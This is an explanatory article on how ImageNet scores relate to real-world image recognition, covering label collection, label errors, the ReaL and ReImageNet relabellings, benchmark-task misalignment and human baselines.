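# Closing the gap between ImageNet scores and real-world image recognition by changing training or test data

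## What an ImageNet score measures and what it stands for

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare programs that recognise objects. *ImageNet* (Deng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the collection with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and a goal of around 50 million images. By August 2014 it held about 14 million. Most people who say "ImageNet" today mean a much smaller part of it, the dataset for the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual contest. This dataset has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one label per image. The organisers kept back the labels of another 100,000 images to decide the contest, so published comparisons mostly use the validation images.

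The contest made the dataset famous. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the competing entries by about 11 percentage points, and for years afterwards new computer vision methods gained acceptance largely by raising the ImageNet score. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), papers on visual recognition still report accuracy on the validation images more often than any other number.

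People care about a program's ImageNet score because they take it as evidence that the program can recognise objects in photographs generally, not just in the 50,000 it is tested on. But the score can overstate or understate that ability. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by changing the images and labels used for testing or training. Which change makes sense depends on its cause, and much of the gap comes from how ImageNet was made.

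### How a classifier learns and how researchers score it

An image classifier is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each of the 1,000 classes. During training, a program runs batches of labelled images through the function, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise the labelled class's score for each image. The program goes through the whole training set many times.

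This procedure doesn't define what a whippet is, so a model can reduce its training error by using any pattern in the pixels that tends to go with the label "whippet", whether that is the shape of the dog or the grass of a racetrack behind it.

To score the finished model, researchers run it on images it did not train on. Write *C*ᵢ for the original label of image *i*, meaning the single class that ImageNet's creators gave it, and *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢ₅ for the model's five highest-scoring classes in order. Over *N* images:

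- top-1 accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*c*ᵢ₁ = *C*ᵢ]
- top-5 accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*C*ᵢ is one of *c*ᵢ₁, …, *c*ᵢ₅]

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the contest used the top-5 version because an image may show more objects than its label names. For example, an image labeled "strawberry" may also show an apple. Nothing in the image indicates which of the two the label names, but a model with five guesses can include both.

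Unfortunately, allowing five guesses also excuses guesses that are unrelated to the image. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) imagine a photograph of a miniature schnauzer in a street scene. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects that could well be in the scene gets nothing.

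Top-1 accuracy is now the usual figure, and it is high. EVA-02, the best model that Volkov and colleagues tested, matched the original label on 91.3% of the validation images that show at least one ImageNet object.

### How the images got their labels

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". The contest organisers chose 1,000 sets such that none is an ancestor of another. In the first year they drew the sets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. For 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to make the contest a harder test of fine distinctions, which is why 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

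For each class, the creators then queried several image search engines with the WordNet synonyms. Search engines return a limited number of results, so the creators expanded the queries with words from the parent class ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. Each image returned was already labeled with the class they had searched for.

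The last step was human checking on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia, and a grid of candidate images. They ticked the images that contained an object of that class, following instructions to ignore clutter, other objects and partial obstruction. Several workers judged each image, and it went into the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The required majority varied by class, because people agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.

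The workers never chose between classes, and they did not know what the other 999 were. A worker who sees a small rough-haired dog under the heading "Norfolk terrier" will probably tick it, and would probably tick it under "Norwich terrier" too.

The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, report that independent checkers found 99.7% of images correctly labelled across a sample of classes, and that their own inspection of 1,500 contest images turned up five errors. Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators relabel the whole validation set, and report that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the checks differed in which errors they could catch. One image in the later study is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a snake from another continent. The two look almost the same to anyone but a specialist, so a checker who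 asks only whether the proposed label looks right would accept it.

### Benchmark-task misalignment

People measure a proxy when what they care about is too laborious or too vague to measure directly. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the goal of the ImageNet contest as estimating what photographs contain, so that software can retrieve and annotate them. The ImageNet score is a proxy for success at that goal.

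Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, use the term benchmark-task misalignment for a systematic difference between what the benchmark rewards and what the real task requires. Random labelling mistakes lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so the models can still be compared. A systematic difference changes which behaviour earns points, so a model can raise its score by getting better at something the real task doesn't require. A score alone doesn't show whether a benchmark is misaligned, because a model can do badly on a well-aligned benchmark or very well on a misaligned one.

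To measure the misalignment they took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected fresh judgements in two steps.

The researchers first made a shortlist of possible labels for each image, because no untrained person can hold 1,000 classes in mind. They combined the original label with the top five predictions of ten different models, which gave about 14 labels per image. Nine workers then judged each pair of image and label by answering the question used to build ImageNet, which is whether the image contains an object of that class. A label's selection frequency is the share of workers who said yes. To catch careless workers, the researchers included at least five known examples of the class in each grid of 48 images, and they discarded about a tenth of the completed tasks.

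In the second step, new workers saw each image with its shortlist. They picked one label for each distinct object and then a label for the main object, a question the original process had skipped. The team used 6,761 images in this step, leaving out those on which the original label had already won clearly. They also left out 150 images in which no worker had found the labelled object, since these were probably labelling mistakes.

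The first step suggests that the original check could filter out little. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the original. This happened even when the picture contained a single object, for which workers sometimes accepted up to ten classes. When they had to choose between labels side by side, they chose far fewer.

This finding shows that the workers' check was weak, not that 40% of the labels are wrong. Most people cannot tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier in ImageNet, and the search engine may well have had the breed right. If workers accept several incompatible labels for one image, their approval is weak evidence for any of them, and the label's accuracy depends mostly on the search engine. If the search engine mixed up two classes, nobody later in the process could correct the error. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that people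 could not tell apart, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", and on several such pairs no model did much better than chance. Workers received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer".

In the second step, Tsipras and colleagues found that 2,156 of the 10,000 images contain objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Some combinations recur often, such as suit and tie, or keyboard and space bar. Top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on these images for every model tested. The drop almost disappeared when they measured multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it names any object in the image. Much of the drop therefore came from models naming an object that was in the image but didn't match its ImageNet label.

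The score understates the models in that respect, but the next finding is less favorable to them. In 650 of the 2,156 images, most annotators named a main object different from the original label. A model that names the most prominent object should do poorly on these images, yet the models matched the original label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

One example is the pickelhaube, the spiked helmet of the Prussian army. A typical photograph in this class shows a soldier wearing the helmet and a uniform. Annotators call the uniform the main object, and "military uniform" is also an ImageNet class, yet models predict "pickelhaube", which matches the original label. They can probably do this because of how the images were collected. A search for "pickelhaube" returns soldiers in uniform, while a search for "military uniform" seldom returns a spiked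 helmet. In the training set, a uniform together with a spiked helmet therefore nearly always has the label "pickelhaube". A model that has learned this rule scores well on ImageNet, but the rule describes search results and may not hold for photographs people take on their phones.

This explanation is plausible, but the study does not establish it. Tsipras and colleagues infer it from accuracy figures and from which objects appear together; they did not alter the images to see what the models respond to. A model that recognises an odd-shaped helmet more easily than a coat would give the same answers. "Helmet" is also a correct answer, since there is one in the picture. The case does show that a model can raise its score by guessing which of several correct answers the dataset uses as the label.

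They also measured how often workers accepted each model's predicted label as present in the image, and how often the prediction matched what workers called the main object. For the best models of 2020, with top-1 accuracy of up to about 85%, both figures were almost the same as for the original labels. The original labels matched the workers' main object on only about 80% of images.

Tsipras and colleagues concluded, it seems correctly, that ordinary crowd workers could no longer tell whether another point of accuracy came from better recognition or from a closer fit to ImageNet's peculiarities. Crowd workers' judgments had been used to build the benchmark, but they were too coarse to check further progress on it.

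The count of multi-object images is probably too low, because an object could only enter the shortlist if it was the original label or one of the ten models guessed it, and all ten had been trained on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation images and found several classes in 33.3% of them, partly because their annotators at first aimed to mark every object they could find.

### Four places where the gap can come from

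Faulty labels are only one reason an ImageNet score can mislead. The photographs may be an unrepresentative sample of the world, the model may rely on cues that work only within the dataset, and the task itself may be one that nobody needs done. Each of these problems requires different data.

| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | Change to the test data | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
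| Labels | The original label is wrong, or is one of several right answers | Annotate the images again, accept any correct class, have experts review the remaining errors | Remove wrong labels, add missing classes |
| Sample of images | The photographs are more alike than those a model meets elsewhere | Collect new images, or keep the ones that models get wrong | Add broader data from the web, or generated images |
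| Cues | A background or texture gives the class away | Change the background or texture and test again | Train on altered copies, swap backgrounds, balance the examples |
| Choice of task | Users need something other than these 1,000 classes | Test on the application itself | Add examples from the application |

The sources overlap. The pickelhaube example is a problem with both labels and cues, because the single label omits a second correct answer, and that omitted answer became a hint. New labels on the test images would stop models from scoring higher by using the hint, but would not remove it from a model that had already learned it.

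The clearest evidence on how the choice of images affects scores comes from *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023). They built a substitute for ImageNet from LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned images from web pages. They selected an image if its caption contained the name of a class and closely matched the class's definition, and no annotator looked at the image. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on the substitute than on ImageNet. Images within a class also varied more than they do in ImageNet, and the models did worst in the classes with the most variety.

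One explanation for why ImageNet's classes are less varied than those chosen by caption is that ImageNet's workers saw the picture before they voted. A person who decides at a glance whether a picture shows a teapot will favour pictures that look like the standard teapot, so the vote narrows the class even if no worker makes a mistake. A caption contains much less information than the picture, so choosing by caption preserves more variety. As this explanation predicts, in a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set that came in several versions, images that fewer workers had selected looked more like those chosen by caption.

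Some of the lower score could come from bad labels, because a caption can name an object that the picture barely shows. Shirali and Hardt answer that CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, does about equally well on both sets, within 2 points. But they acknowledge that CLIP also helped select the images. LAION's makers had used it too, to discard pairs whose image and caption did not match, so the selection did not rely on captions alone. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its exact size is less certain.

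When Volkov and colleagues cut each object out of its image and showed models only the cut-out, EVA-02 lost 33.5 points of accuracy, while Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images, lost 15.7. These losses can't be attributed entirely to the missing background, because the cut-outs also include many small objects that models never had to name in the full image, and models trained on whole photographs have little practice with tight crops. With looser crops that held exactly one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as would fit, the losses were 13.6 and 9.6 points. Context matters to these models, but the experiment does not separate legitimate use of context from reliance on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that appears alongside a class in the dataset without making anything a member of it. Separating the two requires changing the background while keeping the object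 the same.

Repairing ImageNet cannot close the part of the gap that comes from the choice of task. *BioBench (2025)* compared the ImageNet accuracy of 46 models with their results on three ecology tasks: identifying species, recognising animal behaviour in drone video, and inferring traits from specimens. Models with higher ImageNet scores did better on these tasks up to about 75% top-1 accuracy, but above that the score no longer predicted the results. This may be partly a statistical effect, since any ranking gets noisier when the models' scores are close together. Whatever the reason, the ImageNet score is little help to an ecologist choosing a model, because every model worth considering is above that threshold.

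### What has to be true for a score to support a claim

Psychologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. An intelligence test yields a number of correct answers, from which people want to draw conclusions about ability. Validity theory studies the assumptions such conclusions need. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine learning with the schema *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. On this view, a benchmark's scores can support a particular conclusion well or badly, but it makes little sense to call the benchmark itself valid or invalid. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions to be true.

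For ImageNet they break the path from score to world into three inferences. The most modest goes from the 50,000 images to other images of exactly the same kind. Let ℓ be 1 when the model's answer differs from the label and 0 otherwise. The measured error is the average of ℓ over the test images:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

A model's average loss on the test images is a good estimate of R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], its average loss over the whole population the images came from, if the test images played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough. ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough, since at 90% accuracy chance moves the score by only about a quarter of a point either way. It is less certain that the images played no part in building the models, because researchers have tuned their methods to them for over a decade.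 When another team rebuilt the test set in 2019, scores fell by 11% to 14%, but the models kept their order and the better ones dropped less. Overfitting to the old images would be expected to make the better models drop more, so the likelier cause is a distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of image in the two sets.

The next inference, from ImageNet to other image benchmarks, requires scores to stay similar when the images, the classes or the scoring method change. In several cases, including Shirali and Hardt's caption-based images, accuracy falls sharply after a fairly mild change, but the ranking of models is much more stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 comparison in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other classification datasets, and a recent one in which six learning methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on a deliberately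 different dataset.

The last step is to draw a conclusion about image classification itself, and evidence from other benchmarks alone can't show whether that conclusion is justified. The 1,000 classes must capture what matters in the task, the photographs must cover what each class name means, and the metric must reward what counts as success. ImageNet falls somewhat short on all three because it has 120 breeds of dog, shows standard teapots and gives each image a single label. Problems with the labels and the choice of task weaken this step, while problems with the sample of images and the cues models use already weaken the previous one when the pictures change.

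Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise against treating a model's ImageNet accuracy as the accuracy to expect elsewhere, and consider the ranking of models safer to rely on. Their case for the ranking is convincing when the differences in accuracy are large. AlexNet reaches 56.5% top-1 accuracy and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, reaches 76.1%, and it would be surprising if AlexNet did better on an ordinary recognition task. The case is weaker for the small differences between current models. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the gains of one model over another shrink once several labels count as correct, and the ecology results suggest that the ranking of strong models may not carry over to specialised work at all.

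## Correct labels: annotating the test images again

The labels are the easiest part of ImageNet to repair because fixing them requires no new photographs or models. People can relabel the 50,000 validation images and score existing models against the new labels. The natural standard is that a label is correct if the image shows an object of the class it names.

A wrong label names something that isn't in the image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car". An incomplete label names one object and leaves out others that are just as prominent, such as the screwdriver and power drill in an image labelled "hammer". Annotators can replace a wrong label and add to an incomplete one, but neither fix helps with an unresolvable pair, two classes with no real difference between them. ImageNet has separate classes called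 "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both contain pictures of sunglasses. A model can only guess which name goes with which picture, so a fair score has to accept either.

Whether a label is correct also depends on which definition of the class one uses. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight, a meaning that got lost when ImageNet's creators collected the images. Nearly the whole class is mislabelled under that definition, but if the images define the class, it duplicates "sunglasses". In the validation set, every image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no kayak class. Someone relabelling the set can mark those 50 labels as wrong or rename the class, and that choice will affect the error rate they report.

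Their audit also found errors that can be identified without a judgement call. The validation set contains 29 pairs of pixel-identical images labelled as different classes. Another 797 validation images have an exact copy in the training set with a different label, so a model that memorised its training data perfectly would be marked wrong on them. Removing all these duplicates raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, from 85.6% to 86.6%.

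### How ReaL collected its labels

Beyer and colleagues published the first new labels for the whole validation set, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"). Like Tsipras and colleagues, they had people compare candidate labels that models had suggested.

They started with 19 models and pooled each model's top guess, some further confident guesses, and the original label. To check the pool, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images by hand. Six of the models were enough, since their suggestions covered 97.1% of the experts' labels and cut the list from 13 candidates per image to 7.4. The team kept the original label without human review where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to review.

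Five raters judged each of these images. For every candidate, a rater answered yes if they were 95% sure the object was there, no if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and maybe otherwise.

To turn five answers into one decision, the team used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A simple majority vote treats every rater as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each rater's error rates from the answers themselves. If *p* is the overall share of candidates that are truly present and *a*ᵣ is rater *r*'s answer, then

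P(present | answers) ∝ *p* · Πᵣ P(*a*ᵣ | present)

and the same holds for "absent". The difficulty is that nobody knows the raters' error rates in advance. The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, works out how often each rater disagrees with it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. On the experts' images, majority voting would have recovered only 71.8% of the labels the experts had given, and the team reports that the Dawid-Skene estimates did better.

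For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater's answer, reasoning that it often came from a specialist website and that ordinary raters can't tell similar species apart. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They dropped the other 3,163 images, which were left with no label.

Because an image can now have several labels, the team scored models by multi-label accuracy. With *p*ᵢ for a model's first guess on image *i*, the formula is:

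multi-label accuracy = (1/|*I*|) Σ [*p*ᵢ ∈ *L*ᵢ\*], summed over the images *i* in *I*

Here *I* is the set of images with at least one valid label, and *L*ᵢ\* is the set of labels the annotators gave image *i*. Later versions of the formula also add any duplicate class to *L*ᵢ\*, so that "notebook computer" counts wherever "laptop" does. Some studies leave out images that show no ImageNet class, as above, while others count every answer to them as right, which raises all the scores a little.

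### What the new labels showed about progress up to 2020

Beyer and colleagues then rescored the leading models of the time and split them into a weaker half, mostly earlier models, and a stronger half. An extra point of top-1 accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

Accuracy on ReaL seems to flatten more than you'd expect just from scores approaching 100%. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, errors fell by 45% on the original labels and by 54% on ReaL. Between ResNet-152 and Noisy Student, the best single model in the comparison, they fell by 47% on the original labels but by only 38% on ReaL. Mistakes remaining in the ReaL labels would also slow progress, since better recognition can't remove them.

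By 2020, the best models described the test images about as well as the original labels used to grade them. When the original labels are scored on ReaL as if they were a model's answers, they reach 90.02%. Noisy Student reached 90.55%, and BiT-L, a large network from Google, reached 90.54%. BiT-L may have benefited from being one of the six models that suggested candidate labels, but Noisy Student was not one of them.

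Beyer and colleagues also tried to show that models were exploiting the labelling process. They imagined an "unbiased oracle" that knows every correct label and picks one at random. On an image with four correct labels, it matches the original label a quarter of the time. Images of the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle matches the original label on 29.9% of them. Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%. They conclude, as Tsipras and colleagues did, that the best models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

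This test is weaker than it looks, and the changing slopes are better evidence. The oracle is the best possible unbiased model only if the original label is a random pick from the objects in the image, which it plainly isn't. People who search for "desktop computer" get pictures of desktop computers, with the monitor as part of the scene. A model that names the subject of the photograph would easily beat the oracle. In the multi-object images that Tsipras and colleagues studied, the original label was usually the main object too. VGG-16, a much weaker network, already reached 60.0% on desktop computers, so most of the excess over the oracle predates the progress that worried Beyer and colleagues.

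The team showed raters the predictions that counted as mistakes and asked whether they were wrong. ReaL had removed more than half of the cases where the label was wrong rather than the prediction, but it was no better than the original labels for closely related species.

Wrong labels matter most when they change which model scores higher. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) audited ten test sets and showed that this can happen, according to Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026).

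### ReImageNet: trained annotators and new definitions

By 2024, several teams had relabelled parts of the validation set, and their corrections didn't match. Of the images, 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study. When Kisel and colleagues compared the results, the reviewers had chosen identical labels for only 33% of the validation set. Each team had interpreted the vague classes in its own way. In some classes, most of the original labels were wrong. An expert who checked four classes from the weasel family found that the original label was right for 68% of the images labelled as minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% (one image) of the black-footed ferrets. Most of the images labelled as black-footed ferrets show pet ferrets.

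Volkov and colleagues, the same group in Prague, then relabelled everything from scratch and released the result, ReImageNet, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators instead of hiring crowd workers. The annotators reversed the original order of work by looking at the images in a class before defining the class.

The team worked through the classes in 97 groups of related classes, typically about seven to a group, so that they would see easily confused classes together. For each class, an annotator studied the pictures, consulted references such as iNaturalist (a site with expert-verified photographs of wildlife), and wrote a working definition in a shared table. When a class's name didn't fit its pictures, the team usually changed the name. For instance, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain ears of grain in general, but nearly all its images show corn.

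The annotators then labeled individual images, drawing a box around each object. They saw the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and up to five boxes suggested by an object detector. They could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or mark the whole image as containing no ImageNet class. The team occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to check whether they agreed.

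At first the annotators had to mark every object, but they ended up marking a sock a few dozen pixels tall in a photograph of a fountain, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the rule to objects a person notices straight away. They also added attributes to settle recurring arguments, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. An attribute can mark an object as a toy or drawing ("rendition"), a reflection, part of a crowd, recognisable only by reading text, or dominant in the scene.

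Annotators are still going over the finished images a second time, using the final rules. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes.

About 12% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. In ReImageNet, 33.3% of images have several classes, more than double the 14.9% in ReaL. This difference reflects the early rule of marking every object.

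The attributes reveal differences that one overall score hides. On the 284 single-class images where the object is recognisable only from text, multimodal language models did 9 to 16 points better than on single-class images overall, while EfficientNetV2 did almost 7 points worse. Every model did worse on toys and drawings, EfficientNetV2 by nearly 10 points and the multimodal language models by 1 to 2.

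### Which models gain from the new labels

Multimodal language models gain 5 to 6 points when scored against ReImageNet's labels instead of the original ones. GPT-5.4, for example, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Image-text models gain 2 to 3 points. Models that learned from ImageNet's training labels gain at most 1.2 points, and EVA-02, the best of them, gains 0.05.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026) had found the same pattern with a partial relabelling. It covered 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife but keeping the dogs, and scored 13 models. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1, narrowing the gap between them from 13.7 points to 7.7. These gains aren't directly comparable with those from August, because this study counted every answer as right on the 4% of images with no valid class.

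Correcting the labels changed only the middle of the ranking. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stayed first and second, and the five multimodal language models stayed at the bottom. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth, overtaken by two versions of SigLIP 2, an image-text model. These three models changed order in the same way on the full relabelling. Their original scores were within two points of each other, so a buyer using those scores to choose between them would have relied on a difference smaller than the effect of the label errors.

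The models rank very differently on the images where the new labels contradict the old one. In the March study, multimodal language models took the top three places on such images with a single object, and EVA-02 came twelfth of 13.

A multimodal language model answers in words, which must then be matched to one of the 1,000 classes. In the March study, the way of asking changed GPT-4o's score as much as relabelling did. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored 70.9% when it described the image freely, and 76.4% when it saw the list of classes and software mapped any answer outside the list to the nearest class name.

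### A worked example: EVA-02

EVA-02 gains almost nothing because two large effects cancel out. Volkov and colleagues divide the 48,114 images with a valid class into four groups, by whether the image shows one class or several and whether the original label is one of the classes shown. Multiplying each group's size by EVA-02's accuracy on that group gives the number of correct answers.

| Group | Images | EVA-02's accuracy, new labels | Correct answers |
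|---|---|---|---|
| One class, original label right | 28,685 | 96.91% | 27,799 |
| One class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 35.58% | 983 |
| Several classes, original label right | 15,279 | 96.68% | 14,772 |
| Several classes, original label wrong | 1,387 | 29.78% | 413 |
| All | 48,114 | 91.38% | 43,967 |

On the same images, EVA-02 matches the original label 91.33% of the time, or about 43,940 times. At most 42,571 of those matches are on images where the original label is right, because every match with a right label is a correct answer, and EVA-02 gives 27,799 + 14,772 = 42,571 correct answers in the two groups where the original label is right. The remaining matches, at least about 1,370, must be on the 4,150 images where the original label is wrong.

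So on at least a third of the mislabelled images, EVA-02 gives the same wrong answer as the label. It gives a correct answer about as often, 1,396 times. With the new labels, EVA-02 loses points for those wrong answers and gains points for the correct ones, so its total score barely changes.

A model could arrive at the wrong label by itself in two ways. It could learn the mistake from training images, if many of the sidewinders in them are labelled "Saharan horned viper", or it could confuse the two snakes because they look alike, as a person might. GPT-5.4's results give some support to the first explanation. GPT-5.4 is about 14 points less accurate than EVA-02 overall, but on the mislabelled images it is right 44% of the time, compared with 34% for EVA-02. If these images were just hard, EVA-02 should have done better on them too.

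Some of the 4,150 original labels may have been right and the new ones wrong, in which case EVA-02 would be losing points for correct answers. These cases can't be identified from the table, because it treats the new labels as the truth. EVA-02 agrees with labels that the annotators rejected at least 1,370 times, but how often those answers are wrong depends on how good the annotators were.

### How far to trust the new labels

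Multi-label accuracy accepts any of an image's labels, so a model that answers "sock" for the fountain image gets full marks. This seems to inflate scores less than one might expect. EVA-02's accuracy rises only from 90.7% on images with two labels to 92.3% on images with six or more, and GPT-5.4's hardly changes either. Images with many labels tend to be cluttered, which makes them harder. Models also mostly name large objects. EVA-02's answer matches the largest object in 59% of multi-label images and the fifth-largest in 10% of the images that have one.

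Still, naming any object in an image is easier than naming the dominant one. On 323 images where several classes are present but annotators considered only one dominant, EVA-02 names that class 74% of the time. Among multimodal language models, Gemma 4 reaches 82%, GPT-5.4 80% and Qwen3-VL only 68%. With so few images, each figure could be off by 4 or 5 points. The boxes allow a larger test on 38,628 crops, each containing a single annotated object. On these crops, the largest SigLIP 2 model slightly outperforms EVA-02, 78.9% to 77.8%. EVA-02's lead on the full images thus depends partly on what surrounds the object.

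The models' influence on the labels is harder to dismiss. ReaL's shortlists could miss objects for the same reason as those of Tsipras and colleagues, and nobody reviewed errors that all the models shared. ReImageNet's annotators could choose any label, but they saw OpenCLIP's suggestions as they worked, which may favour image-text models. In the second pass they see suggestions from multimodal language models, the type of model that gains most from the relabelling.

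The March study gives a sense of how much this could matter. Its annotators reviewed images whose original label they had rejected, this time seeing GPT-4o's answer and three other sets of labels, unnamed and in random order. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with their first verdict, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%. Many of the changes were surely real corrections, since the annotators also often rejected GPT-4o's answer and didn't know which answer was GPT-4o's. But a plausible suggestion could have caused some of them. To find out how many, someone would have to repeat the review with annotators who see no suggestions.

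Both sets of labels suffer from a lack of expertise. More than a third of ImageNet's classes are animals, but none of ReImageNet's annotators is a wildlife specialist. ReaL tried to compensate by counting the original label as a vote on animal images. Given the errors in the original labels for the weasel family, this will sometimes have kept a wrong label. Even the expert who checked the minks could not identify the animal in 30% of the images, because it was too far away or partly hidden.

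Guo compared the two relabellings image by image and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. Because most labels are right, two independent sets of verdicts would agree on about 77%. Both relabellings reject the original label on 3,008 images, ReImageNet alone on 2,402, and ReaL alone on 4,448. ReaL's raters therefore accepted more than 40% of the labels that ReImageNet's annotators rejected. A large share of the labels that only ReaL rejected are on images where its raters accepted none of the suggestions but ReImageNet's annotators drew a box around something.

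Guo gives ReImageNet's share of wrong labels as 11.1%, while Volkov and colleagues give about 12% from the same annotations. Volkov and colleagues count 6,036 wrong labels among all 50,000 images. Guo excludes the 2% of images on which an annotator had pressed "not sure", and counts 5,410 wrong labels among the remaining 48,912. If the two counts otherwise follow the same rule, Volkov and colleagues' count includes more than half of the images Guo excluded. The lower figure is a safer estimate of the share of labels that the annotators confidently rejected.

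Disagreements about single images would matter less if they averaged out over the whole set. Volkov and colleagues scored the same models on several sets of labels, including those of Tsipras and colleagues and a partial relabelling that Shankar and colleagues published in 2020. The table shows their results for two models and the share of images for which each team found a valid class but not the original one.

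| Labels | Images scored | Original label replaced | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | – | 90.7% | 71.3% | 19.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 2.3% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 8.6% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 13.7 |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 9.7% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 10.9 |

ReaL and ReImageNet give nearly the same scores, although they label some images differently. The two smaller relabellings give different scores, and the more willing the annotators were to overrule the original label, the lower EVA-02's accuracy. This makes sense because EVA-02 learned from labels of the same origin. A result like "EVA-02 is 91% accurate on corrected labels" therefore depends partly on how willing the annotators were to overrule the original labels.

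The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 narrows under all four relabellings, so the original labels seem to put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is far less certain, since estimates range from about 1 point to almost 9.

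## Genuine mistakes: reviewing the errors that remain

Even with better labels, accuracy weights all remaining errors equally. To find out how much they matter, someone has to review each one and decide whether it is a real mistake and, if so, how serious.

A genuine mistake is an answer that names something the image doesn't show, while a mismatch is any answer that differs from the label. A wrong or incomplete label can turn a correct answer into a mismatch. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) adds that a label broader or narrower than the true class can do the same. But a model that repeats a wrong label makes a genuine mistake that counts as correct.

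Some cases have no clear answer. One validation image labelled "dough" shows an unbaked bagel, and a model that answers "bagel" is arguably right.

### How people do on the same test

The number of errors a careful person would make is a useful baseline. For years the standard figure for human accuracy came from one person, who labelled 1,500 images for the contest organisers and was scored on five guesses per image. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a year-long study with five people, all co-authors.

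Three of the five first built an answer key. They collected every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 images. Half the images came from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, which four of the paper's authors had published in 2019 as a re-creation of the test set. They marked each of the 182,597 distinct answers right or wrong, so an image could have several right answers.

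All five then trained on other validation images. They practised on groups of similar classes, such as the terriers or the monkeys, with immediate feedback, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling classes apart. For the test, each labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class, and the median labeller spent 36 hours on the task.

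The table gives multi-label accuracy for two models and three of the people. FixRes, the best model tested, had trained on a billion Instagram images.

| | All images | Without dogs | Objects only | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
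| Human C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
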